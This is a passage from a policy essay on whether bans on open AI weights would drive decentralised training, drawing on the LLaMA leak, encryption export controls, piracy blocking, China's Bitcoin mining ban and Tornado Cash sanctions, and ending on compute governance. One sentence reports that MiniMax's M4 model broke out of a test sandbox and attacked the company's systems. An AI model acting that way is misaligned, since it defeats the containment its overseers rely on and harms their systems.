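Closed services are cheap too. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens for its new closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, so the $98 that a volunteer would spend on electricity during a six-month run would buy about 22 million output tokens, not counting the cost of input. But users don't control closed models and can lose access to them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Wang's *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (2026), a commentary on the spread of Chinese models abroad, Anthropic had no quick way to check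 its users' nationality and took both models offline worldwide for 18 days. On 26 June, the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but these partners presumably did not include hobbyists.

An episode like that is a good reason to keep a copy of an open model as a backup, but a weaker reason to train one, since any existing model could fill that role.

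### How quickly would old models lose their value?

A downloaded model works as well after ten years as it did on the first day. It loses value only relative to newer models, and for some purposes it loses hardly any. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. That model would recognise diseased leaves just as well after a ban on new releases.

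For coding and other long tasks, the decline is fast. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months. If open releases stopped and closed models kept to that trend, then after t months closed models would handle tasks longer by a factor of:

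2^((4.4 + t) ÷ 5.5)

The factor is 1.7 on the day of the freeze, 3.7 after six months, 7.9 after a year and 36 after two years. The two-year figure is very uncertain because the trend may speed up or slow down, but a programmer relying on a frozen model would notice the difference within a year.

As the old model falls further behind the closed services, the programmer would be more tempted to subscribe to one, but wouldn't necessarily join a training run. Joining becomes more attractive only when models trained that way overtake the old one, which depends on how fast they improve.

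Covenant-72B lagged 32 months behind Llama 2 70B, once among the best open models, which allows a rough estimate of when pooled training might catch up with the frozen models. If a worldwide freeze began in December 2026 and pooled training stayed 32 months behind, pooled models would match the frozen ones in August 2029. On Mozilla's trend, closed models would by then manage tasks about 100 times as long. For someone who can only run what fits on one card, the date might come about eight months earlier, because models of that size have trailed the best open ones. The contest model Teutonic-I has a much higher exam score, which suggests that the lag may already be shorter than 32 months, but its training data are too uncertain for the score to be relied on. People would also keep fine-tuning the frozen models in the meantime, though, which would raise the standard that pooled models have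 to meet.

Pooling machines to improve an old model, through reinforcement learning or training on newer text, would make sense much sooner than pooling them to train a new one. The first serious collaboration after a ban would therefore probably upgrade an existing model.

### What people did when they lost access

The closest precedent is Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered it only to approved researchers. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four sizes of the model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The download was about 220 gigabytes, which takes roughly eight hours at 60 Mbps. Meta had trained the largest version on 2,048 data-centre chips for three weeks, using more compute than any decentralised run since.

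Meta sent takedown notices to sites that helped people download the weights, with little effect. Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. On 13 March, a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of that model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples for less than $600.

Some developers did train their own models. Meta's licence for LLaMA forbade commercial use, so the start-up Together and a group at Berkeley each set out to reproduce the model without that restriction. Together had already fine-tuned a model over slow connections between separate machines, but for this project it and its partners used a supercomputer at a national laboratory. The Berkeley group used chips lent by Google. Both groups worked openly, in large computing centres. Meta then removed most of the need for a replacement by releasing Llama 2 for commercial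 use in July 2023.

China's blocking of Hugging Face shows how developers responded to a different restriction, the loss of a download site. Users in China reported trouble connecting from May 2023, and Hugging Face acknowledged in October that its site was unavailable there. Developers turned to virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from, and to mirrors, which copy another site's files. Many also used ModelScope, a domestic hub that Alibaba had opened in November 2022 with about 300 models. By the end of October 2023, Alibaba counted more than 2,300 models and 2.8 million developers there.

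So people copied models and moved elsewhere. Chinese companies also trained many models in those years, but they did so in their own data centres and had commercial reasons to do it whether or not Hugging Face was available. They still publish on Hugging Face despite the block, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The third case involved private pressure. Civitai is an American site where people share image generators and small add-ons that teach a generator a particular style or face. In May 2025, its card processor cut it off over sexual content, and the site banned models made to depict real people. Oxford researchers had recently counted almost 35,000 such models available for download, most depicting women and many intended for making sexual images without consent. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded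 them under uninformative names. A separate site helped others find them. Other archives offered mirrors and BitTorrent links.

If the two counts are comparable, that collection saved about a seventh of the banned models. The rest may have survived elsewhere, but they became harder to find, which is the sort of partial success MacCarthy expects from a ban. Anyone who wanted a missing add-on could make a new one on a single graphics card, so they had no reason to train jointly.

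In all three cases, people first copied existing files, then moved to other sites, and trained from scratch only when they had an institution's computers. But none of these restrictions stopped the supply of new models. The cases are therefore good evidence of what happens to existing files, but offer little evidence of what would happen if nobody published new models.

### Companies would have fewer ways around a ban

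A hobbyist can keep a downloaded model on a drive and tell nobody. Companies would have a harder time hiding one because customers, auditors or employees might report them. They also usually run large models on rented servers, so a ban on hosting would affect them quickly.

The origin of a commercial model is hard to hide, as the coding company Cursor found. When it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it described the training but didn't name the underlying model. According to Wang, it took a developer less than 24 hours to find an identifier in the service's logs that began with "kimi-k2p5", for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. No government investigator was involved in the discovery. Moonshot's licence required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, and Cursor was taking in about $167 million a month.

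Wang also names the legal-software company Harvey and the information company Thomson Reuters among firms that have rebuilt products on Chinese open models. The head of technology at Thomson Reuters compared sending queries to somebody else's model to renting a house, and training one's own to buying. But these companies continued training an existing model. Governments that want independence from foreign suppliers often do the same. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of state-backed projects outside the United States and China, in which 40 language-model projects disclosed their method. Nineteen built on an existing open model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both.

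A company that lost access to its open model could subscribe to a closed one, switch to an approved open one if the law allowed any, or train its own. If the ban covered only release, the company could lawfully train a model in an ordinary data centre and keep the weights private. Training secretly on strangers' gaming computers would be slower, and the company would have to trust those strangers with its data. The users most able to pay for new models are therefore the least likely to train them secretly.

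### Would China keep supplying new models?

An American ban would not stop Chinese labs, the main source of new open models, from releasing them. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026, the largest such family there. After the June order against Anthropic's models, the analyst Saif Khan predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would shift further towards Chinese open-weight models.

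Continued supply from China is less certain than it was a year ago. In early July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Days later, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source at a conference in Shanghai, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw both signals as part of a move towards a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

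On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. By Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, a model would be restricted if it met any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations when exported

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would qualify on size alone. Almost nothing that runs on a gaming card would qualify at all.

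"Restricted" here means that the exporter needs a licence, which the draft makes easy to get. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that open-source releases would receive automatic licences, more or less on application. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also requires companies to register before they license any listed technology for use abroad, and this rule took effect immediately. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week.

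CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the same month, described the draft as a sign of a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) was milder, saying that Beijing was not cutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could. The second reading fits the text better. A licence that officials grant automatically is hardly a barrier, but they could stop granting it automatically without a new law.

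Cost may limit the supply of open models as much as policy does. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites reports from April that some Chinese laboratories had begun to keep their latest weights private because they could not afford to give away models that were expensive to train. In 2024, Long predicted that companies in general would do the same.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is the clearest example so far. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported on 16 November that the 2.4-trillion-parameter model would be available only through Alibaba's own services. Stan describes this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Alibaba had published the weights of only one earlier Max model, Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. Alibaba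 was therefore returning to its usual practice, and it still promises to release the smaller Qwen4 models.

Other laboratories are also becoming more selective about what they release. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) reported in December that MiniMax and DeepSeek were delaying the release of their frontier weights. MiniMax also left some capabilities out of the public version of its new model, M4, after the model broke out of a sandbox during tests and attacked the company's own systems.

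Even so, large releases have continued. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became downloadable the same week China proposed the controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praised it as the largest open model in the world. A Communist Party newspaper would be unlikely to do so if the leadership had decided to end such releases. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) noted that people had been predicting a closed Chinese system since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, "yet the open releases have kept coming."

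### Has joint training grown where releases shrank?

There is no sign yet of users training their own models. Alibaba's decision is too recent to have had much effect, but American open models began falling behind Chinese ones earlier, and developers switched to the Chinese models. By September 2025, 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models, by Stanford's count.

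Decentralised training grew fastest between 2020 and 2025, when open models were becoming better and more plentiful. It slowed in 2026, just as some Chinese laboratories began to withhold models. This timing counts against the idea that a scarcity of open models has been the main motive for decentralised training. It doesn't prove that abundance helps, because better methods and cryptocurrency funding probably explain most of the growth.

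A real test would need both countries to restrict releases at once, and even then volunteers might be unable to replace the models that became scarce. Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold their largest models, with trillions of weights, which volunteers are least able to replace, while companies still give away the small models that volunteers might manage to train.

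## What happened when other open technologies were restricted?

No government has yet cut off the supply of new AI models, so people who predict the effects of a ban usually argue from older technologies. Restrictions on encryption, file sharing, Bitcoin and the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash often reduced the activity or kept ordinary people away from it, while determined users carried on. This record is more mixed than opponents of restriction suggest when they cite the first three as proof that bans on software and computing don't work. Bitcoin mining is the closest of the four to distributed training, because it needs expensive machines that run for months and not just a copy of a file.

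### Encryption: quick to spread, slow to reach ordinary products

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Officials generally moved weaker products, those with 40-bit keys, to the Commerce Department's lighter controls, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

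A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. A hundred computers, each testing a million keys per second, could try them all in about three hours. The same computers would need about 10²³ years to try every 128-bit key.

The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. In June 1991, somebody posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program by the software engineer Philip Zimmermann, on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Zimmermann consistently denied putting it on the internet himself. In September 1993, a federal grand jury ordered two American companies that sold versions of PGP to hand over records of its distribution abroad. By then, PGP was running on thousands of computers around the world, according to a press report from the time, *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines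 Privacy Programs*.

Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 without saying why. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes one of them, William Keane, as stressing that the law had not changed and that anyone planning to offer encryption online had "better check with the State Department first". The investigation had not taken PGP out of circulation. But its few thousand users were a tiny share of computer owners, and the government cared more about the encryption that companies would build into ordinary products.

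Americans could use or import any encryption they liked, but US export controls still affected what was sold at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product, so the administration used export rules to influence what they sold domestically. The law professor Michael Froomkin concluded in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that export control probably slowed the spread of cryptography within the United States as well as abroad.

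Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke the encryption on a single session of the export version. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Millions of people therefore had encryption that a determined amateur could break, even though PGP was free to download.

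In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength after a single review, and let people post free source code online if they notified the government. Software companies had lobbied for the change for years, and courts had begun to treat source code as speech. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys created to comply with the old export rules, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

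Nobody has measured how much encryption people would have used without the controls. PGP was awkward to use, and online shopping had barely begun, so demand might have been low anyway. Soon after the end of 1996, computer scientist Dorothy Denning wrote in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* that the use of encryption was "skyrocketing" at home and abroad. The controls were still in force, so they evidently did not stop the growth. They did weaken many products for several years, which was a significant effect, though a smaller one than keeping the technology secret would have been.

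### File sharing: blocking one site or fifty-three

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs never passed through Napster's servers, but the company kept the index of who had which song, which gave the record industry a target for a lawsuit. A court ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs off the service, and it shut down in July 2001. Programmers were already building networks without a central index. In Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, each computer passes a search on to its neighbours. With BitTorrent, people downloading a file trade pieces of it, so no single machine has to supply it.

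These designs were much harder to shut down, but people still had to find the files. Many relied on The Pirate Bay, which indexed BitTorrent downloads without storing any films. Others used cyberlockers, which store complete files, and link sites, which help people find them. British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, with 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. The blocks did not remove any sites or files from the internet. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) used the blocks to test whether the number of blocked sites matters.

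Their data came from a company that pays people to install software that logs the websites they visit. For 2014, they had monthly figures on 24,620 British users over seven months. For the earlier blocks, the company would release only totals for ten groups of users. The blocks applied to almost everyone, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had seldom or never done so. If a block changes behaviour, it should change the behaviour of heavy users most.

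| Block | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Use of virtual private networks (VPNs) | Visits to paid services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 2012 | Down 80–95% | Up for BitTorrent sites | Up | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Down 80–90% | Down for cyberlockers, not for BitTorrent sites | Up | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 88% | Down | No clear change | Up 7–12% |

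People went elsewhere after the 2012 block, but some of them paid instead after the larger blocks. In the lower estimate for 2014, a person's later use of paid services rose by 1.04 per cent for each monthly visit they had made to the blocked sites, which compounds to about 23 per cent for someone who had made 20 visits a month.

The typical change was small in absolute terms. People who had used the blocked sites visited paid services 0.155 to 0.253 more times a month, or about one extra visit every four to six months. Those who had not been paying for a service became 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to start.

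Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked by making pirated films harder to find rather than by frightening people. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, but in 2013 only visits to cyberlockers fell, and cyberlockers depended on link sites, some of which were blocked. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive because heavy users were already visiting other BitTorrent sites more often before the block began.

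Some of the difference between the blocks' effects may come from better legal alternatives rather than from their size. Netflix came to Britain only in January 2012, four months before the first block, and paid streaming was far more popular by 2014. That would matter for open models too, since a user who loses one today can turn to a closed service that is often better.

The researchers followed users for only three months after each block, so people may have found new pirate sites later. Heavy users' visits to other pirate sites were already falling before the 2014 block, and the researchers make no claim about how much of the later fall the block caused. Their research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, although they say the association had no control over the work.

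Evidence from online piracy suggests that removing files works better than removing only the links to them. The shutdown of Megaupload, which held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, raised Hollywood's digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent, according to one study that Danaher and colleagues review. When Kino.to, a German site that only provided links, closed, new link sites replaced it and legal viewing did not rise. Continued enforcement also matters. A Swedish law that made it easier to sue file sharers raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, but sales returned to normal as enforcement slackened.

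### Bitcoin mining: most of it moved, and some of it hid

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess numbers, and whoever finds a suitable one earns new coins. A network's hashrate is the number of guesses its miners make per second, usually measured in exahashes (10¹⁸ guesses) per second, or EH/s. In the spring of 2021, China had almost half of the world's hashrate. That June, its government banned mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation.

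The best data come from University of Cambridge researchers, who asked mining pools (groups whose members share their winnings) where their members' machines appeared to be. The world total is more reliable than these locations, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly the network finds suitable numbers. In the table, the totals up to January 2022 follow from the published shares. The last row comes from the mining company Luxor, which uses its own method.

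| Date | World hashrate (EH/s) | Reported in China (EH/s) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 161 | 70.9 | 44% |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 137 | 30.5 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 188 | 39.6 | 21% |
| June 2026 | 940 | 115 | 12% |

Much Chinese mining did stop at first. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the world's total hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, which miners could not have caused by disguising their locations. If China had 44 per cent of the hashrate beforehand and nobody else cut back, at most about a seventh of Chinese mining continued. *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) used another measure and reported that the network lost over half of its hashrate between its peak and its lowest point.

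Machines then moved abroad in shipping containers. By August, the United States had 35.4 per cent of the hashrate, up from 16.8 per cent in April, and Kazakhstan had 18.1 per cent, up from 8.2. The ban sped up a shift that had already begun. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China’s Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that China's share fell from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, before the ban. The ban reduced mining worldwide for only about six months, as global hashrate had almost returned to its old level by late December and set a record in February 2022.

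The reported zero for July and August is much less believable. The Cambridge figures rely on miners' internet addresses, and anyone can appear to be in another country by using a VPN or another proxy. PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid* pointed out at the time that illegal miners would probably do this. Ireland and Germany together accounted for more than 9 per cent of the reported hashrate in August 2021, although the researchers knew of little or no mining there.

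In September, China's reported hashrate jumped from nothing to 30.5 EH/s. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that miners were unlikely to have built or found that much hidden capacity in a month. More likely, it argues, some had kept mining behind foreign IP addresses and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. The global total supports this explanation. It rose by only about 16 EH/s that month, so lower figures for other countries must have offset almost half of China's apparent gain, probably because many of those machines had been in China all along.

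If the January 2022 figure is right, China had 56 per cent as much hashrate as in May 2021, all of it illegal. Miners hid by scattering small operations and using electricity from outside the public grid. Some of this capacity presumably shut down in June and later restarted, but the data cannot show how much, or whether the same people were running it.

Hidden mining has continued in China. In November 2025, GulfBase (2025) republished a Reuters report that gave two estimates of China's share of mining, 14 per cent and 15 to 20 per cent. Sales of mining machines provide a check that doesn't depend on internet addresses. Canaan, a large manufacturer, made 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. This is good evidence of a revival, although sales figures don't show where buyers installed the machines.

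This mining may not all be underground. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported that suppliers had been sending notable batches of machines to Xinjiang, a region with more electricity than it can transmit elsewhere. The Reuters report linked the revival partly to local governments that had built too many data centres. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that new projects were under construction there. Such projects would be hard to hide from local officials, who may be tolerating some of them.

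Enforcement still has some effect. Luxor's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that Chinese hashrate fell by 8 per cent over the previous year, and attributes the fall partly to enforcement in Xinjiang. The current 115 EH/s is more than China had before the ban, but newer machines make far more guesses for the same electricity, so China's share of global hashrate is a more useful comparison, and it has fallen from 44 to 12 per cent. That is a partial success for a government that wanted less mining on its own territory, although nobody knows how far the share would have fallen without a ban.

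Philpot also gives an example of how easy it is to misread activity under a ban. Venezuela's hashrate rose by about 20 per cent in one quarter of 2026, even as the government reaffirmed its ban on mining. But the state runs most of the country's mining, and the crackdown targeted private miners using the residential grid.

### Tornado Cash: fewer users, but the program kept running

Every payment on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, is public. Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that hides who paid whom. Users deposit a fixed amount of Ethereum's currency, ETH, into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. A pool with few users offers little privacy, but if 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH, an outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing which of them made a particular withdrawal.

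In 2020, the developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash gave up their power to change the program, after which nobody could switch it off. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Americans could no longer legally deal with it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined its transactions from January 2020 to December 2023.

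Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply and stayed low. Average weekly deposits dropped from about 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses making deposits fell from 297 a week to 70. This was partly because Tornado Cash's main websites went offline and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions connected with it. People could still use the program directly, but that took more skill.

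Brownworth and colleagues nevertheless thought Tornado Cash remained viable, because all the pools except the largest held more after the sanctions than before. That comparison is generous because the "before" figure is an average that includes early 2020, when the service was new. Withdrawals outnumbered deposits after the sanctions, so the pools together must have contained fewer deposits at the end of 2023 than just before the announcement. Fewer people were also making deposits. Someone using Tornado Cash in 2023 could still get some privacy, but less than in the summer of 2022.

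The sanctions had a slower effect on the companies that process transactions. Specialist firms called builders assemble most of the blocks of transactions that Ethereum adds to its public record. For the first year, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally increased. A court upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had stopped including these transactions. After that, almost all Tornado Cash transactions handled by the 12 builders in the study went through one company, Titan Builder.

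Brownworth and colleagues rightly see this dependence on one builder as a sign of fragility, but it also shows that the other builders' compliance achieved little. Titan assembled about 10.6 per cent of blocks, so a user who needed a Titan block would wait about two minutes on average. Stopping the transactions altogether would have required every builder and every proposer to refuse them, including those outside the United States.

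The builders and proposers who kept processing Tornado Cash transactions did not do it for extra money, since blocks containing them paid lower fees, by 15 to 23 per cent in most comparisons. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the motive was philosophical. The figures are equally consistent with indifference, because a company that does not filter its transactions will include Tornado Cash's along with everyone else's.

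Because Ethereum addresses do not reveal where people live, the researchers could not tell how many of the remaining users were Americans breaking the law and how many were foreigners to whom the sanctions did not apply. They followed only Tornado Cash, so some of the missing users may have moved to similar services. Their data also end before November 2024, when an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers because a program that nobody controls is not property it can block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but in August 2025 a jury still convicted Roman Storm, one of the program's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

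### How much like these is training a model?

| Activity | Cost of taking part | Payment | Need for coordination | Does one success serve everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using encryption software | A free download | None | Two people who want to write to each other | Yes; anyone can copy the program |
| Sharing music and films | A free download | None, but users avoid paying for films and music | Some people must keep sharing files | Yes; one copy can supply everyone |
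| Mining Bitcoin | Special machines and cheap electricity | Automatic, in proportion to the work | Very little, since each machine guesses separately | No; miners must keep working to keep earning |
| Using Tornado Cash | A fee and some legal risk | None for users; those who process blocks earn fees | Privacy depends on many people using the same pool | No; the pools need a steady supply of users |
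| Training a model jointly | A good graphics card or a server, for months | Usually none, or a cryptocurrency | Machines must exchange results throughout the run | Not during training, but anyone can copy the finished model |

Encryption and file sharing are good analogies for copying the weights of an existing model, and poor ones for training a new one. To keep a file from spreading, the authorities have to stop everyone who has it. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them does is:

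1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

A secret training run becomes harder to hide as more people join. If 1,000 volunteers take part and each has a 1 in 500 chance of giving the run away, the chance that it stays secret is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. The volunteers' chances would not really be independent, since one careless organiser could expose everyone. Even so, a secret collaboration may fail if any one member talks, unlike copying, which needs only one person willing to disobey the ban.

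A copied film is as good as the original, and everyone who downloads it can help distribute it. Napster's users could move to Gnutella in an afternoon because the songs were already on their computers. But downloading an AI model doesn't help produce the next one, which can't be shared until someone supplies the computing power to train it.

Cryptocurrency mining is a closer comparison to distributed training because it also needs hardware and electricity for as long as it continues. Chinese miners responded to the ban mostly by moving abroad, though some small miners stayed and mined secretly. People who train models together would probably do the same if one country capped training and others did not. A project could put its organisers and its largest machines abroad, where the run would be legal. Volunteers who stayed in the country with the cap might still join secretly.

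Even so, mining is much easier to continue under a ban than joint training. A mining machine needs very little bandwidth and its guesses don't depend on other machines, so if 44 per cent of miners stop, the rest can carry on at full speed and earn a larger share of the coins. A training run that loses 44 per cent of its machines takes nearly twice as long, and the model is further out of date when it is finished. The run may also stop completely if the missing machines include the ones that coordinate the rest, as Pluralis's own nodes did for Pluralis-8B.

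Miners also earn a currency that they can sell anywhere in the world, and they can earn it without meeting or trusting anyone else. Contributors to Covenant-72B earned cryptocurrency too, but a ban could destroy much of that currency's value, and volunteers in other training runs usually earn nothing.

Training is easier to conceal than Bitcoin mining in one respect. Bitcoin machines can only mine, so owning a room full of them is suspicious where mining is illegal. Training can run on gaming cards, which many people own for lawful reasons, and seeing a card does not reveal what it is calculating.

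Tornado Cash, like distributed training, depends on other people taking part. When casual users left, it became less private for those who stayed, which gave them a reason to leave too. A training run that loses casual volunteers also becomes less worthwhile for the rest. However, Tornado Cash could survive with few users because its pools were still there and it needed only one block builder willing to include its transactions. A half-trained model is of little use, and no single volunteer with a gaming card can finish training it.

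Once a model is finished, the comparison with copying applies again. A group might need hundreds of people and half a year to train it, but a single member with the complete weights could publish them in an evening. A government would therefore have its best chance to stop a dangerous model during training. Afterwards, it could only make the file harder to find, as British courts did with pirated films.

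### Why people remember the bans that failed

The failed bans that people usually cite are a biased sample of technology restrictions, because failures make better stories. The PGP case involved a sympathetic programmer facing a grand jury. When export rules led a company to leave strong encryption out of a product, journalists had no event to report, and customers never knew it had been left out.

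This bias can be large. Suppose governments restrict ten technologies, and six of the restrictions work while four fail. If people remember 90 per cent of the failures but only 20 per cent of the successes, they will remember 3.6 failures and 1.2 successes on average, and conclude that restrictions fail 75 per cent of the time when the true figure is 40 per cent.

Danaher and colleagues list nine earlier studies of piracy enforcement. Three found no benefit, including those of Kino.to and a Dutch block on The Pirate Bay. The other six found at least a partial or temporary effect. Either side can therefore mislead by citing a single case, such as The Pirate Bay to argue that blocking never works or Megaupload to argue that it does.

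Kazakhstan's restrictions on Bitcoin mining are cited less often than China's ban. Kazakhstan had 18.1 per cent of the world's hashrate in August 2021, after many Chinese miners had moved there. The government then raised taxes on mining, rationed electricity and cracked down on unregistered miners. By June 2026, the country had about 15 EH/s, or 1.6 per cent of the total. Power shortages and low Bitcoin prices also contributed to the decline. China kept a much larger share of the world's mining after its ban than Kazakhstan did after its restrictions.

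There is also an opposite bias, because a ban looks successful when people evade it unnoticed. In the summer of 2021, the Cambridge data suggested that China had eliminated mining, but a month later the same data ranked it second worldwide. Evidence of no underground training after a ban would need similar caution, especially if it came from internet addresses.

Except for encryption, these technologies were also well established before governments tried to restrict them. Napster had tens of millions of users when it closed, and China's mining industry already had machines, skilled workers and suppliers. Restrictions on activities that have not yet caught on seldom become famous, because few people have anything to lose or any habit to continue in secret. Joint training is still at that stage, with only a few hundred outside machines in the most open run so far. A ban would therefore affect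 far fewer experienced participants than China's did, and there would be much less existing activity to drive underground.

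## Could a regulator detect a distributed training run?

A regulator could probably detect a company that spread a large training run over several sites, because the company would have to obtain thousands of specialised chips and hire people to maintain them. A large volunteer network would be even easier to find, since it has to advertise for members. A few people training on gaming computers they already own would be the hardest to detect, but they could not train a very capable model.

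How much a regulator needs to detect training depends on the law. A government that banned only the release of weights could wait for somebody to publish a model, which is hard to do unnoticed. It would need to detect training only if it also limited training or wanted to stop a dangerous model before anyone could copy it.

### Why regulators have relied on large sites

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because they can be detected, counted and kept from particular users, and because few companies make them.

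A cluster of 20,000 H100s is easy to detect because it draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and needs a large industrial building, permits and a substantial grid connection. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

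A reader commenting on Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay about compute thresholds added a moral argument. If a company refuses safety testing, the reader would rather switch off its data centre than jail its employees, because chips have no rights.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on these properties. It required companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s, if the chips were in a single data centre and connected by fast links. A company with the same number of chips in several buildings might have had no cluster to report, although it would still have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations.

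Sastry and colleagues warned in a 2024 footnote that decentralised training might make AI computing less detectable. They also pointed out that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, so even a government that knew the location of every data centre would need further evidence.

### What distributed training changes

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan, is the most useful account of the problem. It distinguishes a company that trains across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from a community that pools its members' machines, because policymakers often confuse the two.

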